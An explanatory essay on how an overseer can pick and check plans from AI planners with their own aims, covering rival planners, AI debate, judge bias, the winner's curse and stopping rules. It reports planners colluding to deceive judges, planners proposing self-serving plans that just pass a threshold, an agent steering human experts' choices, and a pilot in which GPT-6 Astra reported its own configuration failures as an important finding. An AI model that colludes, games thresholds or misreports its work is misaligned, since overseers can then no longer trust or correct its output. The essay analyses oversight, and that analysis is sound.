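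Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The planners can be ranked by how good each one's best plan is for the overseer. If the planners know one another's options, the overseer gets a plan at least as good as the second-ranked planner's best at any equilibrium, where no planner could gain by changing only its own proposal. The overseer doesn't need to know anything about the planners' options in advance.

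The fixed rule for ties matters because, if the overseer tossed a coin instead, both planners could propose 11 hours and neither would gain by improving its offer. A would get an average of $250 (half of $500) from the tie, but only $200 by winning with 10 hours. B would get an average of $200 from the tie, but only $150 by improving its offer.

Competition works best between similar planners. If each planner has ten plans, and the plans' values to the overseer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overseer loses on average at most 0.10 with two planners and 0.05 with five, compared with picking freely from all the plans. The benefit disappears when one planner is much better than the others. If B's fastest schedule took 12 hours, A could propose an 11-hour schedule without losing to B, and adding five more planners like B would not change that.

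The guarantee disappears when planners know only roughly which plans the others have. Suppose each planner's slowest schedule takes around 11 hours and is worth $500 to it, and its fastest takes 9 hours and is worth $100. If everyone else proposes their slowest schedule, a planner with an even chance of winning expects $250 from doing the same. Proposing the 9-hour schedule would guarantee a win but earn only $100. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that equilibria of this kind exist in which every planner proposes the plan that is worst for the overseer out of those it has, even when all the planners are equally capable. As the number of plans available to the planners grows, the overseer's loss can approach the full difference between the best possible plan and the worst.

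This result relies on planners whose interests strongly oppose the overseer's. Hajiaghayi and colleagues find a more hopeful outcome when the interests are unrelated. In one such case, every planner can offer the overseer's favourite plan, and with many planners none could gain more than about 0.39 by switching, which is still a considerable incentive on a scale where a planner's best plan is worth at most 1.

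An overseer therefore has a reason to keep rivals apart, so that they search in different directions, and a reason to let them see what the others can offer. It might get some of both benefits by having the rivals search separately first, then letting them see one another's proposals and improve their own. The theorem doesn't cover this, because a planner's proposal needn't reveal its other options, but it would at least stop A from holding out for 11 hours once B had offered 10.

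Several AI systems with different aims can also be useful as advisers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that competition between them can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI system, if the user's aims are close to some weighted mix of the systems' aims. For example, a contractor who cares about both time and cost could do well with one adviser that cares only about time and another that cares only about cost. If both secretly favoured the same plaster supplier, no mix of their aims would match the contractor's. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) adds that a similar condition may not be enough if each company has to offer all its users the same AI system, because there are then equilibria in which the systems tell users nothing useful.

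These results all assume that the planners compete. In the table, A and B would both do better by agreeing to propose 11 hours every time and take turns winning. Over many jobs, A would average $250 instead of $200, B would average $200 instead of nothing, and the contractor would wait an extra hour each time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) raises the same concern about AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other, since advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Two copies of one model may not need to communicate, because each can work out what the other is likely to propose.

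A single outsider can break such an agreement, though. One rival's 10-hour schedule is enough to show that the 11-hour schedule the others agreed on isn't the best, even if most of the planners are colluding. A majority vote, by contrast, is safe only if most of the voters are honest. The overseer could bring in another company's model or an ordinary solver, and pay for any proposal that passes the tests and beats the current plan. The 9-hour bound also holds whatever the planners agree, so the contractor would still know that the 11-hour schedule might be up to two hours longer than necessary.

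### Debating a plan

An overseer can easily check a rival schedule, but not a rival research programme. If another AI system proposes a different way to develop a cheaper battery, the overseer has to decide which programme is more promising, and may not understand either very well.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 for situations like this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who won. Each debater can attack one part of the other's argument, then one part of the reply, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. For instance, a disagreement about a three-year budget might narrow to the price of a particular furnace.

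*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the main theoretical result, which is that debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and coNP, so debate can settle whether a schedule is the shortest possible. The debate would be brief, because the planner names a schedule, the rival names a shorter one if there is one, and the judge compares them. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the rival never misses a shorter schedule.

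Real debates have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debates made human judges more accurate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) ran a small test with older models on school mathematics and found that an AI system had more reason to tell the truth in a debate than as the judge's only adviser.

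Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings to estimate how often oversight of a stronger AI system would succeed. Debate did best of the four methods they compared, but it succeeded only 51.7% of the time when the gap in general ability was 400 points. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would be expected to win about 10 games in 11. These studies mostly used questions with known answers, so they don't show how well a judge can decide whether a better plan exists.

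### How one mistake can hide in a long argument

Debate also has a theoretical problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can produce a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, and an equally capable opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Later versions of debate avoid this problem for some kinds of question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a version that makes explicit which arguments are safe.

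In one debate protocol, a debater called Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. Her opponent, Bob, can either object that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors or pick one of the smaller claims to examine next. If he picks one, Alice splits it the same way, and the process repeats until a human judges the last claim directly.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a conclusion that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 are sound and support the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 are and do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error by picking one of the 66 at random, even if he has no idea which papers are bad.

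Suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support it. A single bad paper among those 50 would overturn the conclusion, and Bob's chance of picking it might be just 1 in 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive, so he doesn't have to look for the bad paper.

The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the smaller claims so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. No weight can be negative. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each paper needs a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 4. With 50, a single error is enough, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob chooses each claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice's errors have a combined weight of at least 1, so he picks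 one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

With d levels of splitting, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose the 99 papers each depend on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, which makes 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity ρ is 4 at every level, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. After 200 runs, with one question to the human in each, the chance of catching it is about 96%.

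Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human questions, without using any knowledge of how the human reaches an answer. But Alice can still lose with a true conclusion if every argument she has for it is too sensitive.

### Why "nothing better exists" is hard to debate

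Li and colleagues' measure suggests that the claim to have the best plan is among the hardest to defend in a debate, though they don't apply it to optimality themselves. A planner can argue that no better plan exists by dividing all the possible plans into q regions and claiming, for each region, that it contains no better plan. A single false claim makes the conclusion false, so every claim needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is q.

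Suppose that the planner has found a 10-hour schedule for the original seven jobs and claims that it is the best. The overseer could sort the possible schedules by which jobs share a crew with one particular 5-hour job. Each of the other six jobs either shares that job's crew or doesn't, which gives 2⁶ = 64 regions. Two of these contain a 9-hour schedule, so a rival that searches one region at random has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing one of them. If the planner had offered the 11-hour schedule instead, six regions would contain a better one, and the chance would be about 1 in 11. Better plans become rarer as the planner's plan improves, so a rival's failure to find one becomes weaker evidence that none exists, just when the overseer most wants to know whether to stop.

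Splitting each region into smaller ones doesn't help. If each region is split into q parts at each of d levels, the sensitivity of the whole argument is qᵈ, which is also the number of smallest regions. The debate about published papers needed a few hundred questions instead of nearly a million, but here a rival without a lead must search everything.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a simpler check with the same difficulty. An organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts, and checks one of its J requirements at random. If there is a conflict, this check finds it with a probability of at least 1/J. If the schedule breaks only one of 50 requirements, the organizer would have to check 48 of them to have a 95% chance of catching it. An organizer can check all 50 in an afternoon, but a planner's rival looking for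 a better plan may face more regions than anyone could search.

A rival with a clue about where to look for a better plan is in a much better position. For example, the idle hours in the 11-hour schedule suggest looking at how the 5-hour jobs are paired. The planner can also avoid the difficulty if it has a different kind of argument. The proof that no schedule takes less than 9 hours only compares the total work with the number of crews, so a judge can check it without dividing the schedules into regions or sampling them. Whether a planner can defend an optimal plan in debate therefore depends largely on whether a short argument for it exists, and some plans may have none.

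Li and colleagues' limit applies when the judge is a black box. If a mathematical problem is fully written out, the debaters can inspect the rules for deciding each case, and complexity theory offers stronger methods that use those rules. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would carry over to human judgment, which the battery programme depends on. A rival could still name a line of battery research that the planner has ignored, such as sodium batteries, and make the planner explain why it left them out.

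## Choosing between rival plans and knowing when to stop

The contractor can choose between two schedules by calculating how long each takes, because a 9-hour finish is better than an 11-hour one. If a company has two three-year plans for developing a cheaper battery, someone has to judge which will do better before either starts, because the company could only compare the batteries' actual costs after carrying out both.

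### Picking the better of two ideas

AI research is well suited to testing this kind of judgment, because many ideas take only weeks to try and the results are numbers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ideas that conference papers had tested against each other, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. An AI model summarised each idea in a standard format, without its results, and the judge had to say which idea had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The test used 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea too recent for the models to have read about.

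Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The majority of the five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up older papers got 29 right (64.4%). It scored 77% on all 1,585 pairs.

Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and random guessing would get at least 29 of them right about 4% of the time. But the scoring was harsher on the AI system than on the experts. The experts judged each pair once, while the system judged each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and was marked wrong if its answer changed.

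This scoring rule also makes it harder to tell what Wen and colleagues mean when they describe models without the special training as "no better than guessing". A judge that always picks the first idea scores 0%, one that guesses afresh each time scores 25%, and one with fixed but baseless preferences scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% without the training. If it changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, it would have been right on 65% of the others, so it may have been better at judging ideas than its score suggests.

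In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same scoring rule on pairs from public leaderboards. After training, a model small enough to run on one graphics card picked the winner in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The small model was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the others, so many of its mistakes were on pairs where the wrong choice made little difference.

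Both models scored only about 46% on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Those pairs were also more recent, so it isn't clear whether the new subject or the new ideas caused the drop. Either way, the battery company should pay more attention to the 46% than the 77%, unless it can find a judge trained on the results of many battery programmes.

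Even a judge that is right 77% of the time can easily miss the best of several plans. Suppose an overseer uses a three-round knockout to choose between eight battery programmes, and the best has a 77% chance of winning each comparison. It wins the knockout 46% of the time. That is far better than the 12.5% chance from picking at random, but the overseer still picks an inferior programme more than half the time.

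In these studies, reading the judge's reasons was little help in checking its judgments. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, its accuracy was about 48%, compared with 77% when they trained it to give only the answer. Mule and colleagues had more success with reasoning, but one of their models ended up giving superficial justifications, such as that an idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. That model scored highest of all their models on the test set from Wen and colleagues, at 67.5%.

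Appearances can mislead people too. The human experts often preferred the more mathematical of two ideas when it was the worse one. The trained system did not share this bias, but it mildly preferred complex and specialised ideas. When the losing idea was the more specialised one, the system's accuracy fell from about 81% to 62%. A planner that knew this could make its plan sound more specialised.

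Ideas are hardest to judge when nobody has tried them. Mule and colleagues argue that AI-generated ideas often bring no real improvement in practice. They cite *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a 2025 study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang that scored research ideas again after people had carried them out. Wen and colleagues ran their system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

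### Predicting results and learning from them

An overseer can ask how well a plan will do instead of asking which plan is best. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models descriptions of 1,173 machine-learning experiments and asked them to predict each experiment's score. The models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same project. An error of 1 meant that the prediction was off by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

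Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61. Some error is unavoidable because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate this unavoidable error at 0.21 or more. The best models had closed about half the gap between the two figures. At the recent rate of progress, models would close 90% of it by late 2030. These experiments took hours on a single processor, so a three-year programme should be much harder to predict.

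AI systems do better when they can run experiments and learn from them. In the main part of *TasteVal*, models and human experts designed experiments for eight research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same results. This suggests that a company choosing between two battery programmes could instead pay for the first two months of each and decide after seeing the results.

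The problems in *TasteVal* all came with a reliable way to score progress, which the battery company wouldn't have after two months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

A trial can also go wrong in ways that make a good plan look bad. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An overseer should check that a trial worked properly before dropping a plan because of poor results.

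### Judges with favourites

A planner is a poor judge of its own plan. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies in which AI models rated their own writing and judgments more highly than those of other models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased.

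*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* points out that a model might prefer its own output partly because that output is better. But quality doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, and other models in the same family are also biased towards its output. The obvious precaution is to use a judge from another company and put all the plans into one format, as Wen and colleagues did with their ideas, but the judge may still recognise a familiar style of planning.

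A planner can still influence the choice when a person makes it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four points in the analysis each had two defensible options. At each point, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who didn't know about the coin toss, chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

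Both options were defensible, so none of these choices was necessarily a mistake, but they affected the final advice. The coin tosses alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Afterwards, more than half of the specialists described the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments.

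If the battery company's managers hear the planner's case for one programme before forming a view, their approval may therefore add little information beyond the planner's own recommendation. Managers could write down their own choice first, or hear an equally strong case for each programme from separate AI systems. Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't test either remedy in the experiment described here.

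### The winner's curse

Even an impartial judge will tend to overrate the plan it ranks highest. Suppose that ten planners each propose a plan for another building project, and that every plan would really take 11 hours. An estimator predicts how long each will take. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one hour.

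The contractor picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which averages about 9.5 hours, but the work takes 11. With a hundred plans, the lowest estimate would average about 8.5 hours, and the work would still take 11. This effect, known as the winner's curse, occurs even though the estimates are honest and don't favour any particular plan, because the contractor has picked the plan whose time was most underestimated.

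| Equally good plans | How much the top score overstates its plan, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the judge makes errors, then the more plans it compares, the more the top score overstates the winning plan's quality. The overstatement grows slowly after the first few plans, but AI systems can easily produce a thousand.

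The curse applies to judges as well as plans. Wen and colleagues also report a "best expert" score of 60%, which they calculated by picking the most accurate of the five experts on each topic and scoring that expert on the same answers. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently at random would have got about 69% right on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the experts could tell which ideas would work.

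Plans usually do differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. The overseer can correct for the rest by moving each score towards the average. Let m be the average true value of plans of this kind, τ the standard deviation of their true values, and e the standard deviation of the judge's errors. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is

m + w × (score − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + e²).

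Suppose battery programmes have an average value of 60 points, their true values have a standard deviation of 6, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 8. Then w = 36 ÷ 100 = 0.36, so the overseer should keep only about a third of each score's distance from 60. The top score out of ten averages 75.4, but the programme that received it has a true value of 65.5 on average. That is better than a random programme, but worse than the programme with the highest true value of the ten, which averages 69.2.

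This correction can change the order of the plans when some have been tested more than others, but not when the judge is equally accurate about all of them. Suppose one programme scores 76 after a quick reading, with an error of 8 points, and another scores 72 after a careful pilot, with an error of 3. The corrected values are 65.8 and 69.6, so the company should choose the second programme, even though its original score is lower. Without the correction, an overseer who keeps collecting untested plans will eventually find one that seems to beat a well-tested plan.

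To estimate w, the overseer can have two judges score the same plans separately. If their errors are independent and about equally large, the correlation between their scores is w. Two AI judges may well share some errors, such as overrating specialised plans. The correlation would then be higher than w, and the overseer would correct too little.

A simpler remedy is to evaluate the winning plan again and use only the new score to decide what to expect from it. The second evaluation's errors didn't affect which plan was chosen, so the selection doesn't bias the new score upward. In *TasteVal*, the models choose between their solutions using one set of data, and Jaffe and Sherburn grade the chosen solution on another. The second evaluation has to be independent of the first, because a judge that misunderstood the plan the first time could repeat the mistake.

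Good experimenters also guard against the curse during the work. In the *TasteVal* runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they changed nothing. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result held.

### Whether the next plan will be better

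An overseer who can always ask for another plan also has to decide when to stop. Suppose that a planner has made n proposals and the overseer can rank them without error. If the proposals are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, there is a simple formula for the chance that the next one beats them all:

1 ÷ (n + 1).

After n proposals, the next one has a 1 ÷ (n + 1) chance of being the best so far, because the best of the n + 1 proposals is equally likely to be in any position. That chance is 10% after nine proposals and 1% after 99. The overseer can use this formula without knowing how the plans' values are distributed.

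By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one of the next k proposals beats all of the first n is k ÷ (n + k). After ten proposals, the overseer would need ten more for an even chance of an improvement, and after a hundred they would need another hundred. The overseer can use this to set a budget even without knowing how large the improvement would be.

The formula assumes no ties. The contractor's schedules often tie, because each takes a whole number of hours, so for them 1 ÷ (n + 1) is only an upper limit. Once somebody has found the 9-hour schedule, the true chance of an improvement is zero, because no schedule can take less than 9 hours.

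Exchangeability also fails if the planner puts its best idea first, which makes later proposals less promising than the formula suggests, or if it learns from earlier attempts, which makes them more promising. In *TasteVal*, each run had up to 40 hours of computing time. If later experiments had been no better than earlier ones, the last 10 hours would have produced the best result about 25% of the time. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the 30th hour in 21% of its runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 43%. The comparison is rough, because experiments vary in length, but an overseer who assumed that Fable 5.1's attempts were exchangeable would have been too quick to stop it.

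A low chance that the next proposal will be better than the earlier ones applies only to proposals from the same source. If a planner has produced 99 lithium battery programmes and never considers sodium, its next proposal has a 1% chance of beating the other 99. A sodium programme could still be far better than all of them. Different AI systems often propose similar ideas, so adding a second system might not help much.

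### Whether another plan is worth its cost

A 1% chance of an enormous improvement may justify more searching even when a 30% chance of saving the contractor two minutes may not. In the 1970s the economist Martin Weitzman worked out a stopping rule that accounts for both the size of the gain and the time or money spent looking. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule and explains why it works.

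Let X be the value of the next plan, which the overseer doesn't know yet, and c the cost of obtaining and checking it. The stopping value s is the number for which

E[max(X − s, 0)] = c.

The left-hand side is the average gain from one more plan if the overseer already has one worth s. A new plan worth less than s counts as a gain of zero, because the overseer can keep the old one. The overseer should continue while its best plan so far is worth less than s, because another plan gains more on average than it costs, and stop once its best plan is worth more than s, because the average gain is then less than the cost.

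Suppose that plan values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that obtaining and checking each plan takes effort worth 2 points. If the best plan so far is worth 80, the next has a 20% chance of beating it, and when it does, the average gain is 10. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which equals the effort of looking, so the stopping value is 80. If the best plan is worth 70, the expected gain from another is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and the overseer should ask for one. If it is worth 90, the expected gain is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the overseer should stop.

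The cost of stopping too early or too late shows up in the average results, if the overseer can keep asking for as long as necessary:

| Stop at a plan worth at least | Average number of plans | Average value of the chosen plan | Average value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

An overseer who holds out for a plan worth 95 gets better plans than one who stops at 80, but spends four times as much on the search and is much worse off overall.

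Cheaper plans justify a longer search. In *TasteVal*, a run cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, about 32 times as much. If the cost of each plan fell from 2 points to 1/32 of that, the stopping value would rise from 80 to about 96, and the overseer would look at 28 plans on average instead of 5. But using an AI planner may not reduce the time the overseer spends checking each plan. If half of the 2 points was for the overseer's time and that half stayed the same, the total would fall only to about 1.03, and the stopping value would rise to about 86.

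### Plans from different sources

Weitzman's rule also covers sources that differ in quality and in the resources needed to try them. The overseer works out a stopping value for each source, tries the one with the highest value first, and stops when the best plan so far is worth more than the stopping value of every remaining source.

Suppose the battery company can ask one team for a lithium programme and another for a sodium programme, and obtaining and checking each one takes 2 points off the value the company ends up with. The lithium programme will be worth between 50 and 75 points, with every value in that range equally likely. The sodium programme has a 10% chance of being worth 100 points and is otherwise worthless. The average values are 62.5 and 10, so lithium looks like the one to ask for first.

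The stopping values, however, are 65 for lithium and 80 for sodium, so the company should ask for the sodium programme first. If that programme is worth 100, the company can stop. If it is worthless, the company has lost only 2 points and can still ask for the lithium programme. A source with a low average can be worth trying because the overseer can reject a bad plan and lose only the points spent on checking it.

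Choosing between rival plans and knowing when to stop depends on being able to check a plan accurately before committing to it. If the overseer may also accept a plan unchecked, the problem becomes NP-hard, even when each plan has only three possible values. Checking is sometimes unnecessary in that case, because a plan can be good enough on average to accept without it.

When the check is unreliable, the overseer should apply the rule to the corrected scores. In the battery example, the programmes had an average value of 60, the judge's scores had a standard deviation of 10, and only 0.36 of each score's distance from the average was real. If each programme costs the equivalent of 1 point to obtain and judge, an overseer using the raw scores would search for one of at least 69. An overseer who corrects the scores should stop at a raw score of about 63, because any distance above the average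 is mostly luck. The average search is then between two and three programmes instead of five or six. Money for a longer search would often be better spent on more accurate judging.

The rule also requires the overseer to know how the values of plans are distributed. That is reasonable for a contractor who has seen hundreds of schedules, but not for a company planning its first battery programme. The company would have to learn the distribution from the proposals as they arrive. An unexpectedly good proposal could then be a reason to keep searching, because it suggests the planner can do better than the company had assumed.

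### Letting the planner do the searching

So far, the overseer could learn a plan's value only by spending resources to evaluate it. A planner may already know which of its plans are good, but it may have its own preferences and misreport the plans' value. Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues study how an overseer can use such a planner.

Suppose there are 300 possible plans. Each has an independent 1% chance of being worth $100,000 and is otherwise worthless, and checking one costs $900. An overseer who searches alone will usually need many checks, and on average will make a little under $10,000 after paying for them. If the overseer instead asks the planner for one plan and agrees to accept it only if it passes the check, the average is about $94,000. The check prevents the planner from getting a worthless plan accepted, though the planner can still choose whichever good plan it prefers.

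If checking a proposal would take more effort than it could save, the overseer does better to pick the plan with the highest average value without checking any. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that an overseer who can consult the planner without effort needs to consider only two approaches, checking one proposal from the planner or ignoring the planner and searching alone. The better of the two achieves on average at least a third of what the best possible arrangement could, whatever the planner's preferences. If every plan takes the same effort to check, it achieves at least half.

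## Setting a threshold for a good-enough plan

An overseer who asks a planner for one proposal has to decide how good it must be. The overseer could demand the best plan available, but often can't tell whether a plan is the best. The alternative is to set a threshold in advance and accept the first plan that reaches it.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often make difficult decisions by setting an aspiration level, examining options one at a time, and taking the first that reaches it. He later called this satisficing. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a decision maker who knows every option, can work out what each would lead to, and can rank all the results. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated.

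A threshold makes the overseer's job much easier because it turns the objective into one more requirement. Suppose the contractor with seven jobs adds "finish within 10 hours" to the requirements. The 11-hour schedule fails and the 9-hour schedule passes. The overseer can see this from the schedules themselves and no longer has to establish anything about schedules nobody has proposed.

The 9-hour bound helps the contractor choose the threshold. No schedule can meet a threshold below 9 hours, and any schedule that meets the 10-hour threshold takes at most 11% longer than the shortest one.

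Satisficing can also shorten the search. Simon looked at two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could follow about 10²⁴ different sequences. He estimated that a player who looked for a clearly winning sequence, instead of scoring every position to find the best move, would need to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

An overseer with several aims can set a threshold for each. Someone comparing jobs may want a certain salary and a tolerable climate without knowing how much money would make up for bad weather. Similarly, the battery company could require a cost of at most $60 per kilowatt-hour and a prototype within three years, without having to decide how much money a year's delay is worth.

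### How the aspiration level moves

Simon expected the aspiration level to change during a search. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a search rarely ends with nothing. A persistent searcher may widen the search before lowering the standard. For example, if the battery company couldn't find a good enough lithium programme, it might look at sodium first.

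His main example is someone selling a house, who receives offers day by day and can't return to one they have refused. If the seller knows how likely each offer is, the right threshold for any day is the average price they would get by refusing that day's offer and carrying on.

Suppose one offer arrives each day, with every price between $10,000 and $20,000 equally likely, and the seller has to accept whatever comes on the last day. The last offer averages $15,000, so on the day before, the seller should accept anything above $15,000. That rule brings in $16,250 on average, so the threshold two days before the end is $16,250. Three days before the end, it is about $16,950. The threshold falls as the deadline approaches because the seller has fewer offers left to come.

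Most sellers don't know these probabilities. Simon thought they would start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers until they received one they could accept. The stopping value from Weitzman's rule is also a threshold, but calculating it requires knowing what each search costs and how the values are distributed. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon argued that satisficing is useful because it doesn't require these figures. He added that aspiration levels that adapt to experience might lead to the same choices as the full calculation in the long run.

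The lecture also describes two ways to handle a problem that is too hard to solve exactly. A decision maker can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and neither approach is always better. An overseer faces this choice when one planner offers a proof of optimality that covers only lithium batteries and another offers a good programme from a wider range of options that nobody can fully list.

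### A planner that knows the threshold

An AI planner might know the threshold its plan has to meet, whereas people who make offers on a house don't usually know the seller's. If the planner also has aims of its own, it can choose, from all the plans that would pass, the one that best serves those aims. For example, if the planner's owner rents equipment to a contractor by the hour, a contractor who sets a 10-hour threshold will get a 10-hour schedule, even when the planner has already found a 9-hour one.

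The threshold therefore guarantees only a minimum quality for the plans that pass. A higher threshold raises that minimum but makes it more likely that no plan passes.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, worked out how much an overseer loses in this situation. A planner finds n candidate plans, each drawn independently from the same distribution. It knows what each plan is worth to the overseer and to itself, and it proposes one. The overseer sees only that plan, measures its value, and accepts or rejects it. If the overseer rejects it, both get nothing. There is only one planner, so competition doesn't restrain it.

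The benchmark for the result is what the overseer would get on average by examining the same n candidates and picking the best. Without knowing the planner's preferences, the overseer can always set a threshold that secures at least half of that average, whatever the planner wants.

### Why a threshold secures half

The proof uses a prophet inequality, a type of result about problems much like selling a house. A gambler sees n random prizes one at a time and must take each one or lose it for good before seeing the next. A prophet who knew all the prizes in advance would wait for the largest. In 1984 Samuel-Cahn proved that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen fixed threshold wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

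If the candidate plans are lined up from the planner's most preferred to its least, the planner proposes the first one that passes, which is also the one the gambler would take. This order may be the worst possible one for the overseer, but the guarantee holds for every order.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values of the n candidate plans to the overseer, and let x* be the largest. Let θ be the threshold that x* has an even chance of exceeding. A plan's excess is the amount by which its value exceeds θ, or zero if it doesn't. Let E be the expected total excess of the n plans.

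The best plan is worth at most θ plus its own excess, and so at most θ plus the total excess of all the plans. So the overseer's own search yields at most θ + E on average.

With the threshold in place, at least one plan passes half the time, and the overseer then gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2 to the average. Sometimes only one plan passes, and the planner has to propose it, so the overseer also gets that plan's whole excess. For any given plan, the chance that none of the others passes is at least one half, because half the time no plan passes at all. That chance doesn't depend on the plan's own value, so these cases contribute at least E/2. Adding the two gives

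average value with the threshold ≥ (θ + E)/2 ≥ half of what the overseer's own search would yield.

This argument doesn't depend on the planner's preferences. They affect which plan the planner proposes when several pass, but the proof counts only θ toward the overseer's value in those cases.

### Ten candidate plans

Suppose the planner has ten candidate plans, and each is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the overseer. An overseer who could examine all ten and pick the best would get 10/11, or 0.91, on average. Now suppose the planner is fully opposed to the overseer, so it proposes the least valuable plan the overseer will accept. With no threshold, that is the worst of the ten, worth 1/11, or 0.09, on average.

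With a threshold of t, all ten plans fail with probability t¹⁰. Otherwise the overseer gets at least t, so the threshold secures at least

t × (1 − t¹⁰).

This is largest when t¹⁰ = 1/11, which makes t about 0.79. The overseer then secures about 0.72, and one time in eleven no plan passes.

The figure of 0.72 comes from valuing every plan that passes at exactly 0.79. But even a fully opposed planner has to pick from the candidates it has, and the worst one that passes is usually a little above the threshold, so the overseer's true average against this planner is about 0.78.

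Here are the averages for other thresholds, including those for a planner whose preferences have nothing to do with the overseer's:

| Threshold | Chance that nothing passes | Average value, fully opposed planner | Average value, unrelated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.64 | 1% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.79 | 9% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
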